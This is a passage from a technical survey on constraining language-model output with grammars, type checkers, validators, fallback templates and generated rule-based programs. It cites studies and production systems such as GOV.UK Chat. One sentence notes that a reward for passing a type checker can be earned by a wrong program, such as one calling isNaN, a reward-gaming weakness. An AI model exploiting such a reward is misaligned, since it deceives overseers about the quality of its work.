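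One exercise asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Gemma-2-2B normally solved it by calling a function named `isPalindrome` and defining it below. With the checker, the model wrote `is` but could not complete the name as `isPalindrome`, because that function did not exist yet. It wrote `isNaN` instead, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated the same text until it reached the limit on time or tokens.

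Biagiola and colleagues also ran the test suggested above, putting 4,231 of Gemma-2-2B's unconstrained programs, all of which compiled, through the checker. It rejected 982 of them, or 23%. The checker's list of unsupported features explains the failure, and anyone can read its code, so this fault has nothing to do with opaque vectors.

Complete rules worked much better. The researchers had three models write configuration files in TOML, a format with a simple grammar, and counted the files that matched the correct answer exactly:

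| Rules enforced | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Grammar without comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Grammar without a space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar improved the smallest model's result by 54% in relative terms and the 32B model's by 2.5%. It made no difference to the largest model, which rarely made syntax errors.

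Forbidding an optional space cut the largest model's result from 62.5% to 1.9%. The space has no meaning in TOML, so a developer could easily leave it out of a grammar by accident. But the model had learned to write it, probably as one token with the equals sign, and without that token 97% of its runs reached the time or token limit. Banning comments did no harm, presumably because these files hardly needed any. So the damage depends on how often the model would use the forbidden feature, which a developer cannot tell from the grammar alone.

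The complete grammar was still unsound, because it could not stop a file from defining the same key twice. Without rules, Qwen-2.5-32B wrote 102 invalid files out of 1,000, and 66 of these had conflicting keys. With the grammar, 6.6% of its files were still invalid, as one would expect if the grammar prevented every error except conflicting keys.

Developers often have to choose between unsound rules and incomplete ones, since a perfect rule set may be impossible for a complex language. Biagiola and colleagues recommend soundness, because only sound rules guarantee that a finished output is valid. Their results, however, favor completeness when the output can be checked later. The sound but incomplete type checker lowered accuracy, while the complete but unsound grammar raised it or left it unchanged. A compiler can find a duplicate key or a type error in a finished file, but it cannot recover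 a correct program that the decoder prevented the model from writing.

Another option is to train the model to follow the rules. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-32B for programs that passed the checker. Training raised its HumanEval score with the checker from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the trained model scored higher without the checker, at 82.0%. The reward also has a weakness, because a program like the one with `isNaN` passes the checker and earns the full reward.

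### What asking for a format costs

The prompt usually has to ask for the format, and this request alone can change the answer before any mask applies. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) drew attention to the problem by testing models on reasoning tasks, using simple formats with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Much of the later research attributed the loss of accuracy to masking and tried to correct the distortion that masking causes.

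Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two causes by running the same prompts with and without a mask. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They counted an answer as correct even if its format was invalid:

| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
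|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The format request lowered scores by 4.2 percentage points, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. The effect was significant in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these it was already present without the mask. Better decoding can therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

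Enforcement was still clearly worthwhile for a program that needs valid input. If validity and correctness were independent, the share of outputs that were both valid and correct would have risen from about 32% (0.557 × 0.573) to 51% (0.922 × 0.557).

Models also wrote worse prose when they had to format it. On 500 writing tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 56.7 out of 100 for plain text and 49.9 for text with LaTeX markup. Lee and colleagues then removed the markup and had the text judged again, in case the judge had disliked the markup. The score fell slightly further, so the writing itself had become worse.

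Three of the four closed models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed almost no loss on the reasoning tasks when the prompt only requested a format, and some of their results improved. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had special training for structured output, but the results show that the loss is avoidable.

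Enforcing a format could still make GPT-5.4 nano much less accurate. It scored 88.9% on the mathematics problems without a format and about 86% when the prompt asked for XML, but only about 30% when the service enforced XML. The model skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It did as well with JSON as without a format, probably because its training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.

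Leaving the format out of the prompt is not a solution. Lee and colleagues excluded this option because models then produced incoherent text. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, did try it, on school mathematics problems. They compared a mask without format instructions against a simple prompt that asked for JSON, and counted answers that were both valid and correct:

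| Model | JSON prompt, no mask | Mask, no format instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% |

The table doesn't show the effect of masking alone, because both the prompt and the decoding changed. Qwen's large drop doesn't contradict the calculation above, which holds only for a fixed prompt.

Gemma scored zero because it wrapped every JSON object in Markdown code markers, which the parser rejected, even though it solved 88.4% of the problems. GPT-4o did the same with the JSON prompt. A line of code that strips the markers would have made these answers usable, so checking a few rejected outputs before adding a mask is worthwhile. Galeone and colleagues instead used an automatic system that examines failures and rewrites the prompt. It raised the share of valid and correct answers to between 84% and 87% for the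 three small models.

The effect of enforcement also depends on how a model was trained. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that base models, which have learned only to continue text, often benefited from constrained decoding. Models further trained to follow instructions often did worse with it on generation tasks.

### Long schemas, token limits and hard problems

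*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict the good results for closed models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models for which Lee and colleagues found no loss, fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on the hardest level of a competition mathematics collection when the prompt asked for JSON.

The schemas were very different. Lee and colleagues asked for the reasoning and the answer. Fan's prompt took 1,774 characters to describe the object, which had to include a restatement of the problem, the role of every known value, common mistakes to avoid, a check of each step and an alternative method. Each response also had a limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan changed these conditions, most of the loss disappeared:

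| Test of Claude Haiku 4.5 | No format | JSON requested |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, short schema | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Fan, one field for reasoning and one for the answer | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Fan, long schema, 2,048 tokens | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Fan, long schema, 8,192 tokens | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| Fan, long schema, easy problems | 96.0% | 96.0% |

With the lower token limit, 49% of the long-format responses were cut off, and nearly all of those were wrong. Raising the limit recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 lost points. When Fan asked for the same sections in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop.

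Truncation cannot explain every case. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the long schema, although none of its responses reached the output limit and raising the limit barely helped. Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so the loss is greatest on problems near the edge of the model's ability. This fits the results for easy problems, where no model lost more than 4 points with JSON. Fan also examined 81 problems that models solved without the format but failed with it. Haiku mostly skipped reasoning steps, while GPT-4o more often made arithmetic errors.

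A shorter schema can lower accuracy by leaving the model no room to work out the answer. GPT-4o solved 17% of the problems when Fan asked for an object containing only the answer, compared with 58.7% when the object also had a field for reasoning. Forcing GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call similarly reduced its score from 60% to 10%.

The evidence for a loss in stronger models is weaker. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from a mathematics competition without a format and 91.0% with the long schema. It solved ten problems only without the format and three only with it. If the format had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. With extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before the visible answer, the result in JSON rose to 94.7%.

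Fan's main results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loss, but two later runs with the long schema gave 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run. The other conditions had not changed. Fan suspects the provider changed something in its service. If so, a format that works today can fail later even if the developer changes nothing, and the only way to notice would be to test regularly with a fixed set of inputs.

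Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found that output format hardly affected GPT-4o's answers. They varied the format and the instructions separately and tested statistically which of them changed the answers. They tested 24 combinations of eight tasks and three formats, and judged each by a looser and a stricter threshold. In 43 of the resulting 48 scenarios, the format had no significant effect. Under the looser threshold, it had an effect in only three combinations, and in one of those it improved accuracy.

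These results agree with Fan's when the schemas are similar. Yuan and colleagues used one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and GPT-4o already scored at least 88% on half of the tasks. With the same two fields, Fan found no loss for GPT-4o either, even on hard problems (58.7%, compared with 56.3% without a format). The long schema reduced the score to 42.3%.

In the smaller tests, finding no significant effect is also weak evidence that there is none. On one computer-operations task, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the difference was not significant, so the test could easily have missed a loss of the same size. Small models were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios, while the reasoning model o3 was consistently robust.

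The results above are for reasoning tasks. For information extraction, *Lost in Formatting* (2026) reports that changing only the output format sometimes shifted F1 by more than 40%. No format was best in every case, so developers have to compare several on the model and data they will use.

Requiring a format can also make answers less varied, which accuracy scores do not measure. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports a test using questions with many good answers, such as "Name a tree". Models overwhelmingly chose oak even in ordinary text. When the prompt asked for a structured format, average surprisal, which is higher for more unusual answers, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when analysed individually, but all six moved toward the most common answer. If a newsletter should not sound the same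 every week, it may be better to have the model write plain text and a program put it into JSON.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a model loses accuracy because it has to reason and format at the same time, the obvious remedy is to separate the two. In the simplest version, the model first answers in ordinary text, and a second call converts that answer into the required format, with a mask if necessary.

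Lee and colleagues compared two calls with a single formatted answer on the same 72 combinations of model, task and format. Two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and reduced it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. They also recovered most of the lost writing quality. Qwen3-32B's score for LaTeX documents rose from 49.9 to 56.2, almost the same as for plain text. Two calls take longer, however, and use about twice as many tokens.

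Letting the model think before its visible answer needs only one call. This improved accuracy in 43 combinations, with a larger average gain (9.2 points), but reduced it in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. It did not restore the quality of formatted writing, so two calls are the safer choice for prose.

Fan used a single prompt that told the model to solve the problem in plain text and then convert the solution to JSON:

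| Model | No format | Formatting during reasoning | Formatting afterwards | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% | 87% |

These recovery rates probably overstate the benefit of reasoning before formatting, because the prompt for formatting afterwards also used a much shorter schema. A shorter schema alone was enough for Haiku, which scored 86.0% while reasoning and formatting together with a medium-length schema that asked for an approach, a list of steps and an answer. GPT-4o mini scored only 47.1% with that schema, so reasoning first does seem to have helped this model.

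Ray reports a similar gain for four small models. When the models had to put only the answer into an enforced schema, 26.8% of the outputs were valid and correct. Adding a field for a short rationale raised this to 36.5%, and solving the problem before formatting the answer raised it to 40.7%. These figures come from only 20 examples per type of task for each model. Ray also lists 91.5% for delayed formatting in the calendar test, but a program merely rewrote the prompt-only version's objects, so the score had to match that version's.

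The rationale field is the simplest of these options because it needs no second call or special mode. It must come before the answer in the schema, because reasoning that follows the answer can justify it but not improve it. The field should be free text, and the token limit should be high enough for the longest reasoning plus the answer.

A decoder can also switch the mask on partway through. Lee and colleagues cite a method in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger, and the program then enforces the grammar. Another method has the model write a free draft, then uses that draft as additional input when generating the structured version.

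Many current models think before they answer by default, so they already follow this advice, and a short, familiar format probably does little harm to their answers. Separate formatting remains most useful for small models, long schemas and problems a model can barely solve. It cannot correct a wrong draft, and it adds a step in which the model could copy something incorrectly. For names, dates and numbers, a program can compare the finished object with the draft. If a meeting is 30 minutes long in the draft and 180 in the object, the program can reject the object before the meeting is added to a calendar.

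## Giving code the last word: checks, fallback templates and generated rules

A program that rejects a 180-minute meeting still has to put something in the calendar or tell the user it has failed. In a check-and-fallback design, the language model writes a text, a checker tests it, and the program shows it to the reader if it passes. If it fails, the program can ask the model for another one, and after a fixed number of failures it prints a template instead.

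A second design removes the model from the running system. Language models write an ordinary program once, and that program then generates every text.

### How many bad texts get through

Let *e* be the share of the model's texts that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong texts that the checker misses, and *f* the share of correct texts that it rejects by mistake. If the model gets only one attempt, then

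- wrong texts that reach the reader = e × m
- texts replaced by a template = e × (1 − m) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose the newsletter model gets 10% of its items wrong, and the checker misses 20% of the wrong items and rejects 5% of the correct ones. For 1,000 items, these invented rates give the following results:

| Model's text | Passes the check | Fails the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
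| Correct | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Readers get 20 wrong items instead of 100, if the template is always right. They also get the template 125 times, and in 45 of those cases the model's text was fine. If a better model got only 1% of items wrong, 2 wrong items would get through, but about 50 of the 58 templates would replace correct text. So avoiding false alarms matters more as the model improves.

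A second attempt reduces the number of items that fall back to a template from 125 to about 16, because both attempts must fail (0.125² ≈ 0.016). It also lets two or three more wrong items through, because the checker can miss errors in the new text too.

This calculation assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which isn't true for every input. Suppose the model expresses one relation wrongly every time, and the checker has a 20% chance of missing the error in each new text. Each retry gives the checker another chance to miss it, so the probability that a wrong text gets through rises from 20% with one attempt to 67% with up to five (1 − 0.8⁵). Developers should therefore allow only one or two retries and log the inputs that needed them. With greedy decoding, a retry is pointless unless the prompt changes.

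### Facebook's dialogue systems

*Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG* (Arun, Batra and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook used this design in production. Small networks wrote replies about weather, reminders, alarms and the time, with the same labeled brackets that Balakrishnan and colleagues used to enforce plans. Here a program compared the brackets with the plan only after the network had finished the reply, and printed a template if they didn't match.

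On the test data, networks trained on all available examples matched the plan in 99.8% of alarm replies and 91.4% of weather replies. The template would therefore have appeared in about 1 in 500 alarm replies and 1 in 12 weather replies. The weather data had thousands of different plan structures, far more than the alarm data.

In these developers' experience, every reply that failed the check was wrong, but some wrong replies passed. In the terms used for rule sets, the check was complete but unsound. One network for reminders passed the check on 96.3% of the test data, while people accepted only 84.0% of its replies to 150 particularly difficult inputs. Its main error was changing the order of items, which the check allowed.

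Heidari, Einolghozati and colleagues (2021) dropped the brackets in *Getting to Production with Few-shot Natural Language Generation Models*. Brackets make the output longer and slower to generate, and a pre-trained network with only 250 training examples did better when it wrote plain text. But without brackets, a program has nothing to compare with the plan. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network to classify replies as correct or incorrect, using artificially damaged replies as examples of errors, and code acts on its classification.

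They tested two sizes of checker on 493 difficult weather replies, 83 of which were wrong. They set both to accept 94.9% of the correct replies. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Checker | Time per reply | Wrong replies passed | Correct replies rejected | Templates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Small network | 8 ms | 49 | 21 | 55 |
| Larger network | 100 ms | 38 | 21 | 66 |

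The small checker missed more than half of the wrong replies. The larger one did somewhat better, but running it would use up all of the 100 milliseconds that Heidari and colleagues consider a reasonable limit for the whole system.

Real users ask easier questions, and on a more realistic test set of 800 inputs, a similar model was right 97.8% of the time. The check raised this to 98.8%, cutting wrong replies by roughly half, which is consistent with the table. If the checker also rejected 5.1% of the correct replies there, about five out of six templates replaced a correct reply.

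Such a replacement can leave out information. The weather templates contained only simplified content, because the developers considered the domain too complex to write a good template for every combination of facts. A newsletter template that mentions only the employer would also be true but incomplete. If omissions count as errors under the specification, the developer has to count these too.

### Choosing how strict the checker should be

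How many errors a checker catches depends heavily on its training examples. In *Building Adaptive Acceptability Classifiers for Neural NLG*, Batra, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of artificial error. They made the simplest by omitting, repeating or changing parts of a correct reply. For more realistic errors, they hid some of the words and had BART fill the gaps, or added random noise while a network was generating a reply.

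They tested the checkers on 1,470 replies about alarms, of which people had judged 102 unacceptable. These are approximate counts, calculated from the average rates over three runs:

| Errors used to train the checker | Unacceptable replies passed | Acceptable replies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 102 | 1 |
| Simple edits and gap-filling | 79 | 22 |
| Gap-filling only | 67 | 51 |
| Simple edits, two kinds of gap-filling and noise | 6 | 386 |

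The first checker is useless, but a developer who monitored only how often the template appeared would think it excellent. The last one catches nearly everything, but the system would print a template for about a third of replies. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An alarm set for the wrong hour can make someone miss a flight, but a stiff sentence about the right hour does little harm.

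A poor fallback changes this calculation. *SEVerA* (2026) builds agents whose outputs must meet a formal specification, and uses a fallback only if every output sampled from the model violates it. This happened in 2.1% of cases on a set of mathematics problems and, in simulated customer service, in 15.6% of cases for a shop and 21.6% for an airline. The fallback kept the system within the specification, but used alone it solved none of the mathematics problems and only about 5% of the service tasks.

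### Formal checks as a commercial product

Checkers based on formal logic are now available as a cloud service. A customer writes a policy, such as the conditions for a refund, and the service tests a model's answer against it. In the process described in the cloud provider AWS's documentation, the application shows valid answers to the user. If an answer isn't valid, the application has the model rewrite it using the checker's feedback, or asks the user to clarify the question when the wording is ambiguous, and then validates the result again.

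The developer has to build most of that loop. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks return findings but don't block anything. An application that ignores the findings has the kind of decorative check that Handschuh and colleagues warn about.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". This is a vendor's figure, and the calculation above needs missed errors and false alarms separately, not a single accuracy figure. For example, if 1% of a model's answers are wrong, a checker that approves every answer is 99% accurate while missing every error.

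The logic also covers only what the policy states. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy. If a shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days but doesn't update the policy, the checker can produce a valid proof that the correct answer, 60 days, violates the policy.

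Some useful checks need no logic. The customer-support system in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) must support its guidance with quotations from help articles, and code rejects any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the cited article, ignoring differences in punctuation characters. This is a hard constraint on the quotations, but not on the choice of what to quote. In one case, the customer could have been in either of two phases of a procedure, and the system gave guidance for the wrong one.

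The rule also rejects some good advice. Experienced support staff know steps that no article mentions, such as using email when a file upload fails, and the system can't quote these steps until someone adds them to the articles. A better model or checker would not solve this, because there would still be no text to quote.

### A government chatbot with neural checks

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, answers questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that users of the government's app could opt in to the chatbot from May 2026, when the app had 563,000 registered users.

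The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the chatbot first uses a language model to classify the request, for example as a greeting or a request for advice, and to pick a response strategy from a predefined set. For an ordinary question, the system retrieves official guidance and a model writes an answer from it. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the chatbot gives a partial answer or none.

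GOV.UK Chat checks both the question and the answer. According to the design record *Output guardrails* (2024), the team added the answer check after testers provoked answers that the developers didn't think they could prevent by changing the prompt. The developer documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, shows that this check is another call to a language model, which receives a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any that the answer breaks. Code then acts on the result. Only this last step is symbolic, so the check can miss errors like any other judge.

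The rules cover content such as personal information, illegal advice and political rhetoric. An answer can satisfy all of them and still contain an incorrect tax rate, so passing the check is not evidence that the answer is accurate.

The team measured accuracy separately in its pilots. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 90% of answers were accurate and that the chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the accuracy figure covers only answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. These are the developers' own figures, but the standard was strict, and many of the answers that assessors marked as inaccurate addressed only part of the question.

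Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users liked a version that showed the beginning of the answer while the model was still writing the rest. The team would have to redesign some of its checks to offer this, because a program cannot withhold a sentence that the user has already read.

### Scripts for actions and code for values

In customer service, an assistant may also have to cancel an order or refund a payment, and a wrong action is harder to undo than a wrong sentence. Some companies therefore script these procedures. In the assistant described in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), scripts fix the steps of a cancellation or refund, but a large neural model chooses between these scripts, a clarifying question and a transfer to a human. A smaller model then writes the reply from information that the company's backend has validated.

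*Beyond IVR* (2026) reports that a similar design, with structured workflows for telephone support, handles more than 6,000 calls a day in clients' contact centers. This figure comes from the developers. It is evidence that companies use the system, but it doesn't measure how many calls the system handled correctly.

Better evidence supports letting code deliver the data. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, compared two versions of AwardWise, an assistant for finding flights that travelers can book with reward points. After a search, a user might ask for "only afternoon departures". In one version, the model had the whole table of flights in its input and retyped the matching rows. In the version the company uses, the model only translated the request into filter settings. Code then applied the filter and sent the stored rows directly to the screen.

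Hoang scored 339 such requests for each version and counted a result as correct only if every row and field was right. The version with the filter got 92.3% right, and the version in which the model retyped the table got 45.7%. A separate test that used the same request on tables of different lengths shows why. The model retyped five-row tables correctly 83% of the time, but 100-row tables only 6% of the time. The code made no errors in 93 runs.

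Most of these figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer a current model. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the result for retyped tables from 46% to 72%, at five times the cost, and handled longer tables before failing. Current models could probably handle even longer ones. Hoang works for the company that sells the assistant, but both versions used the same model and stored search results, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

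The version with the filter still got 7.7% of requests wrong, mostly because the model misinterpreted them. If the model turns "afternoon" into "after 6 pm", the user sees real flights with correct prices, but not the ones they asked for. Comparing the table with the database would not catch this error.

In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) proposes a remedy for this kind of error. Suppose a manager asks which store sold the most of a product last week. A language model may help interpret the question, but a program must match it to a list of questions that the system can answer. The system then states the exact question in ordinary language, and code builds the database query and computes the answer only after the manager confirms it. The model may word the reply, but the number always comes from the code.

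If no question on the list fits, the system declines. It doesn't need to estimate its own confidence, because it has no way to express an unsupported question as a query. Its coverage is limited because people have to add each new type of question. Users may also confirm a question without reading it carefully. Wu led the development of such a system at Apple between 2021 and 2024, which shows that the design is practical, but Wu gives no figures on how well it performed.

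### A generator written by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of writing scripts, filters and templates. In *CoDial* (2025), a language model turns descriptions of customer dialogues into executable code. GPT-4o wrote 96 such programs, and 86% passed a syntax check. The system regenerates the others until they run, though a program that runs can still produce the wrong questions for the customer.

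Lango and Dušek went further in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* by testing what the generated program writes. Their input is a collection of fact triples, without any example texts by people. Five agents, each with its own role, turn it into a Python program:

1. The test engineer invents small sets of facts with suitable sentences until at least three tests cover every relation. Code discards any test with a relation that isn't in the data.
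2. The software architect designs the program as a list of functions and describes what each one should do.
3. The software engineer writes the functions one at a time.
4. The evaluator runs the program on the tests. A language model then judges whether each text expresses all the facts and nothing else. The round ends early after five failures.
5. The code analyst examines the failures and decides whether to rewrite particular functions or start again with a new design.

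The process repeats until the program passes every test, for up to 10 rounds with GPT-4.1 and 25 with the other models. The researchers ran it three times and kept the program that passed the most tests. For WebNLG, the agents wrote one program for each of 16 subject areas. The programs averaged 168 lines.

A typical program first groups the facts by subject. For John, it might attach "born in London" to the name, write his employer as "works for IBM" and print "John, born in London, works for IBM." It can put new names into these patterns without a neural network.

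Six specialists checked the texts for 100 WebNLG inputs. They compared the GPT-4.1 programs with a prompted model, Llama 3.3 70B, and with a version of BART trained on the WebNLG texts:

| Texts with this fault | Generated program | Prompted Llama | Trained BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported fact | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Minor distortion, such as a misspelled name | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Omission | 6% | 6% | 25% |
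| Bad grammar or hard to read | 19% | 22% | 20% |
| Repetition | 2% | 2% | 8% |

A sample of 100 without errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%, and the automatic evaluation suggests the rate was above zero. On the whole WebNLG test set, a judge model found unsupported facts in 2.9% of the program's texts and 4.4% of Llama's. It found omissions in 11.1% of the program's texts and 8.0% of Llama's. The judge was Llama 3.3, which was rating its own texts and had also evaluated the programs during their development, so it may have favored either system.

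The program was also faster, writing the whole test set in 7 seconds on a CPU, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a GPU.

### Finding and repairing a mistake

Because the result is ordinary code, people can trace each word to the instruction that generated it. Lango and Dušek gave two software engineers 25 texts with one word highlighted in each and asked them to find the line of code that produced it. The engineers took 9.6 seconds on average, and in every case the word disappeared when the researchers removed that line.

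The engineers then repaired every program that had caused an omission the specialists found, without using AI tools. Every repair worked, and almost all took less than five minutes. This is encouraging, but the omission rate was 6%, so there were only about six texts to repair. Fixing one text can also damage others, so a developer should rerun all the tests afterwards.

A program repeats an error whenever it receives the same kinds of facts. If a function mistakes a person's birthplace for their workplace and prints "works for IBM in London", it will make the same mistake for everyone whose birthplace and employer it receives. A random sample of texts may miss the error if that combination is rare. Testing the program on each relation and each pair of relations is therefore more informative than checking more random texts. A subject area with 30 relations has 435 pairs. If a text passes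 such a test, the program will produce it the same way next time, whereas a model that samples its words may not.

The result also counts against the argument from opacity. The networks that wrote the program are as hard to interpret as any others, but they don't run when the program generates text, so nobody needs to interpret them to control the output.

An earlier method from the same group shows why the tests and the overall design matter. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) had a single model write a separate rule for each new combination of relations in the training data. The method needed example texts and produced 3,408 rules, plus about 110,000 more from examples the model invented. People checked 75 texts and found an unsupported fact in 13% of them, compared with 7% when the same model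 wrote the texts directly. The researchers suspect that the invented examples contained false claims, which the rules then reproduced. A programmer could fix such an error in about three minutes, but few would want to inspect more than 110,000 rules.

### Where generated programs stop working

A generated program handles only the relations its developers gave it. If the company adds a field for professional qualifications to its database, someone has to extend the program, whereas a language model could probably write a sensible sentence about the new field immediately. The programs ran without errors on the WebNLG test set, but some failed on other collections because the dates were in a different format.

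Three of those collections used true facts, facts with the names swapped, and invented facts. The judge, again Llama 3.3, gave these results for the GPT-4.1 programs and for prompted Llama:

| Facts | Grammatical, program | Grammatical, Llama | Unsupported content, program | Unsupported content, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73% | 98% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Counterfactual | 52% | 82% | 6.9% | 20.9% |
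| Fictional | 74% | 94% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

The program's texts were clearly less grammatical than Llama's in all three conditions, and only about half were grammatical when the facts were counterfactual. In that condition, the program added much less unsupported content than Llama, but it added slightly more in the other two.

The program's rate of unsupported content doubled with counterfactual facts. The program has no information about which facts are true, so a conflict with prior knowledge cannot explain the increase. Perhaps the swapped names didn't fit the patterns in the code, or perhaps the judge was stricter with false statements, like the judge in the study by Kochelka and colleagues. If the judge was stricter, Llama's figure of 20.9% is probably too high as well.

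Smaller models wrote worse programs. The method also needs input that is already a set of facts, so it would suit the newsletter but not a summary of a novel or an answer to an open question.

A generated program can also serve as the fallback when a model's text fails a check. Facebook's weather templates had to simplify their content because nobody could write a template for every combination of facts. A program that builds sentences from individual facts could cover far more combinations. Its stiff grammar would matter less in a fallback, which readers see only when the model's text fails.

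## Whether symbolic guidance is still needed: instructions, training and edits to internal states

Templates, grammars and checkers take work to write, and developers now have other ways to direct a neural model. They can choose a model with more pre-training, instruct it in plain language, train it further, or edit its internal states while it runs. These methods also test the argument from opacity, that generators are hard to control because nobody can read their vectors. If that argument is right, methods that leave the vectors unreadable shouldn't help much.

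### Pre-training instead of a plan

Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, tested four sizes of T5, from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. T5 had already learned to fill gaps in web text, translate, summarize, classify and answer questions, but not to write from data. They wrote each WebNLG input's fact triples as a single line of text and trained the model to turn that line into a description without an intermediate plan.

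They compared it with DualEnc, the best system at the time, in which one network chose the order of the facts and another wrote the text. Human raters checked 500 texts, half of them from domains that were missing from the training data:

| System | Accurate, familiar domains | Accurate, unfamiliar domains | BLEU, familiar | BLEU, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualEnc, with a planned order | 89% | 66% | 63.4 | 36.7 |
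| T5-Large, without a plan | 92% | 90% | 63.9 | 52.8 |

In unfamiliar domains, the accuracy of DualEnc, the planned system, fell by 23 points, while T5-Large's fell by only 2. Given the single fact that the singer Andra's genre is rhythm and blues, DualEnc wrote "Andra singer is rhythm and blues", while T5 wrote "Andra is a singer who plays rhythm and blues." A single fact needs no ordering, so DualEnc's problem here was the wording. T5 had learned a lot during pre-training about how people describe singers.

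DualEnc had no comparable pre-training, so this doesn't show that plans are useless. When Su and colleagues gave plans to a pre-trained network, BLEU on WebNLG rose by less than one point, but on Wikipedia tables the plans brought the order of the facts much closer to the reference.

T5-Large is an end-to-end network, yet it generalized much better than the system with a separate planning stage. This weakens Tang and colleagues' conclusion that end-to-end networks tend to generalize badly because their features are hidden in a numeric space that people cannot easily analyze. T5-Large also has almost 13 times as many weights as T5-Small, which scored only 38.8 BLEU in unfamiliar domains, and the extra weights can hardly have made its features easier to analyze.

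### Plain instructions

Prompting a model without training it for the task used to work badly. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) prompted three open models of the time, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. They collected new data from public web services so that the models could not have seen matching texts in training. The generated texts were fluent, but human annotators and a GPT-4-based checker both found at least one semantic error in more than 80% of them.

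Song and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. The table gives the average number of errors per text, as counted by GPT-5.1:

| Input | Average length in tokens | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 122 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Ice hockey results | 335 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Phone specifications | 1,280 | 1.05 | 0.49 |
| Weather forecasts | 3,294 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Charts of health data | 3,742 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

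The average number of errors per text sets an upper limit on the share of faulty texts, because every faulty text has at least one error. An average of 0.12 means that at most 12% of the texts about Wikidata facts were faulty. The limit is 37% for ice hockey, 53% for charts and 76% for weather. Even if every phone description had an error, the average share of faulty texts across the five kinds of input would be at most 56%. The comparison with 80% is rough because the two studies used different judges. GPT-4.1 is from early 2025, and current models would probably do better.

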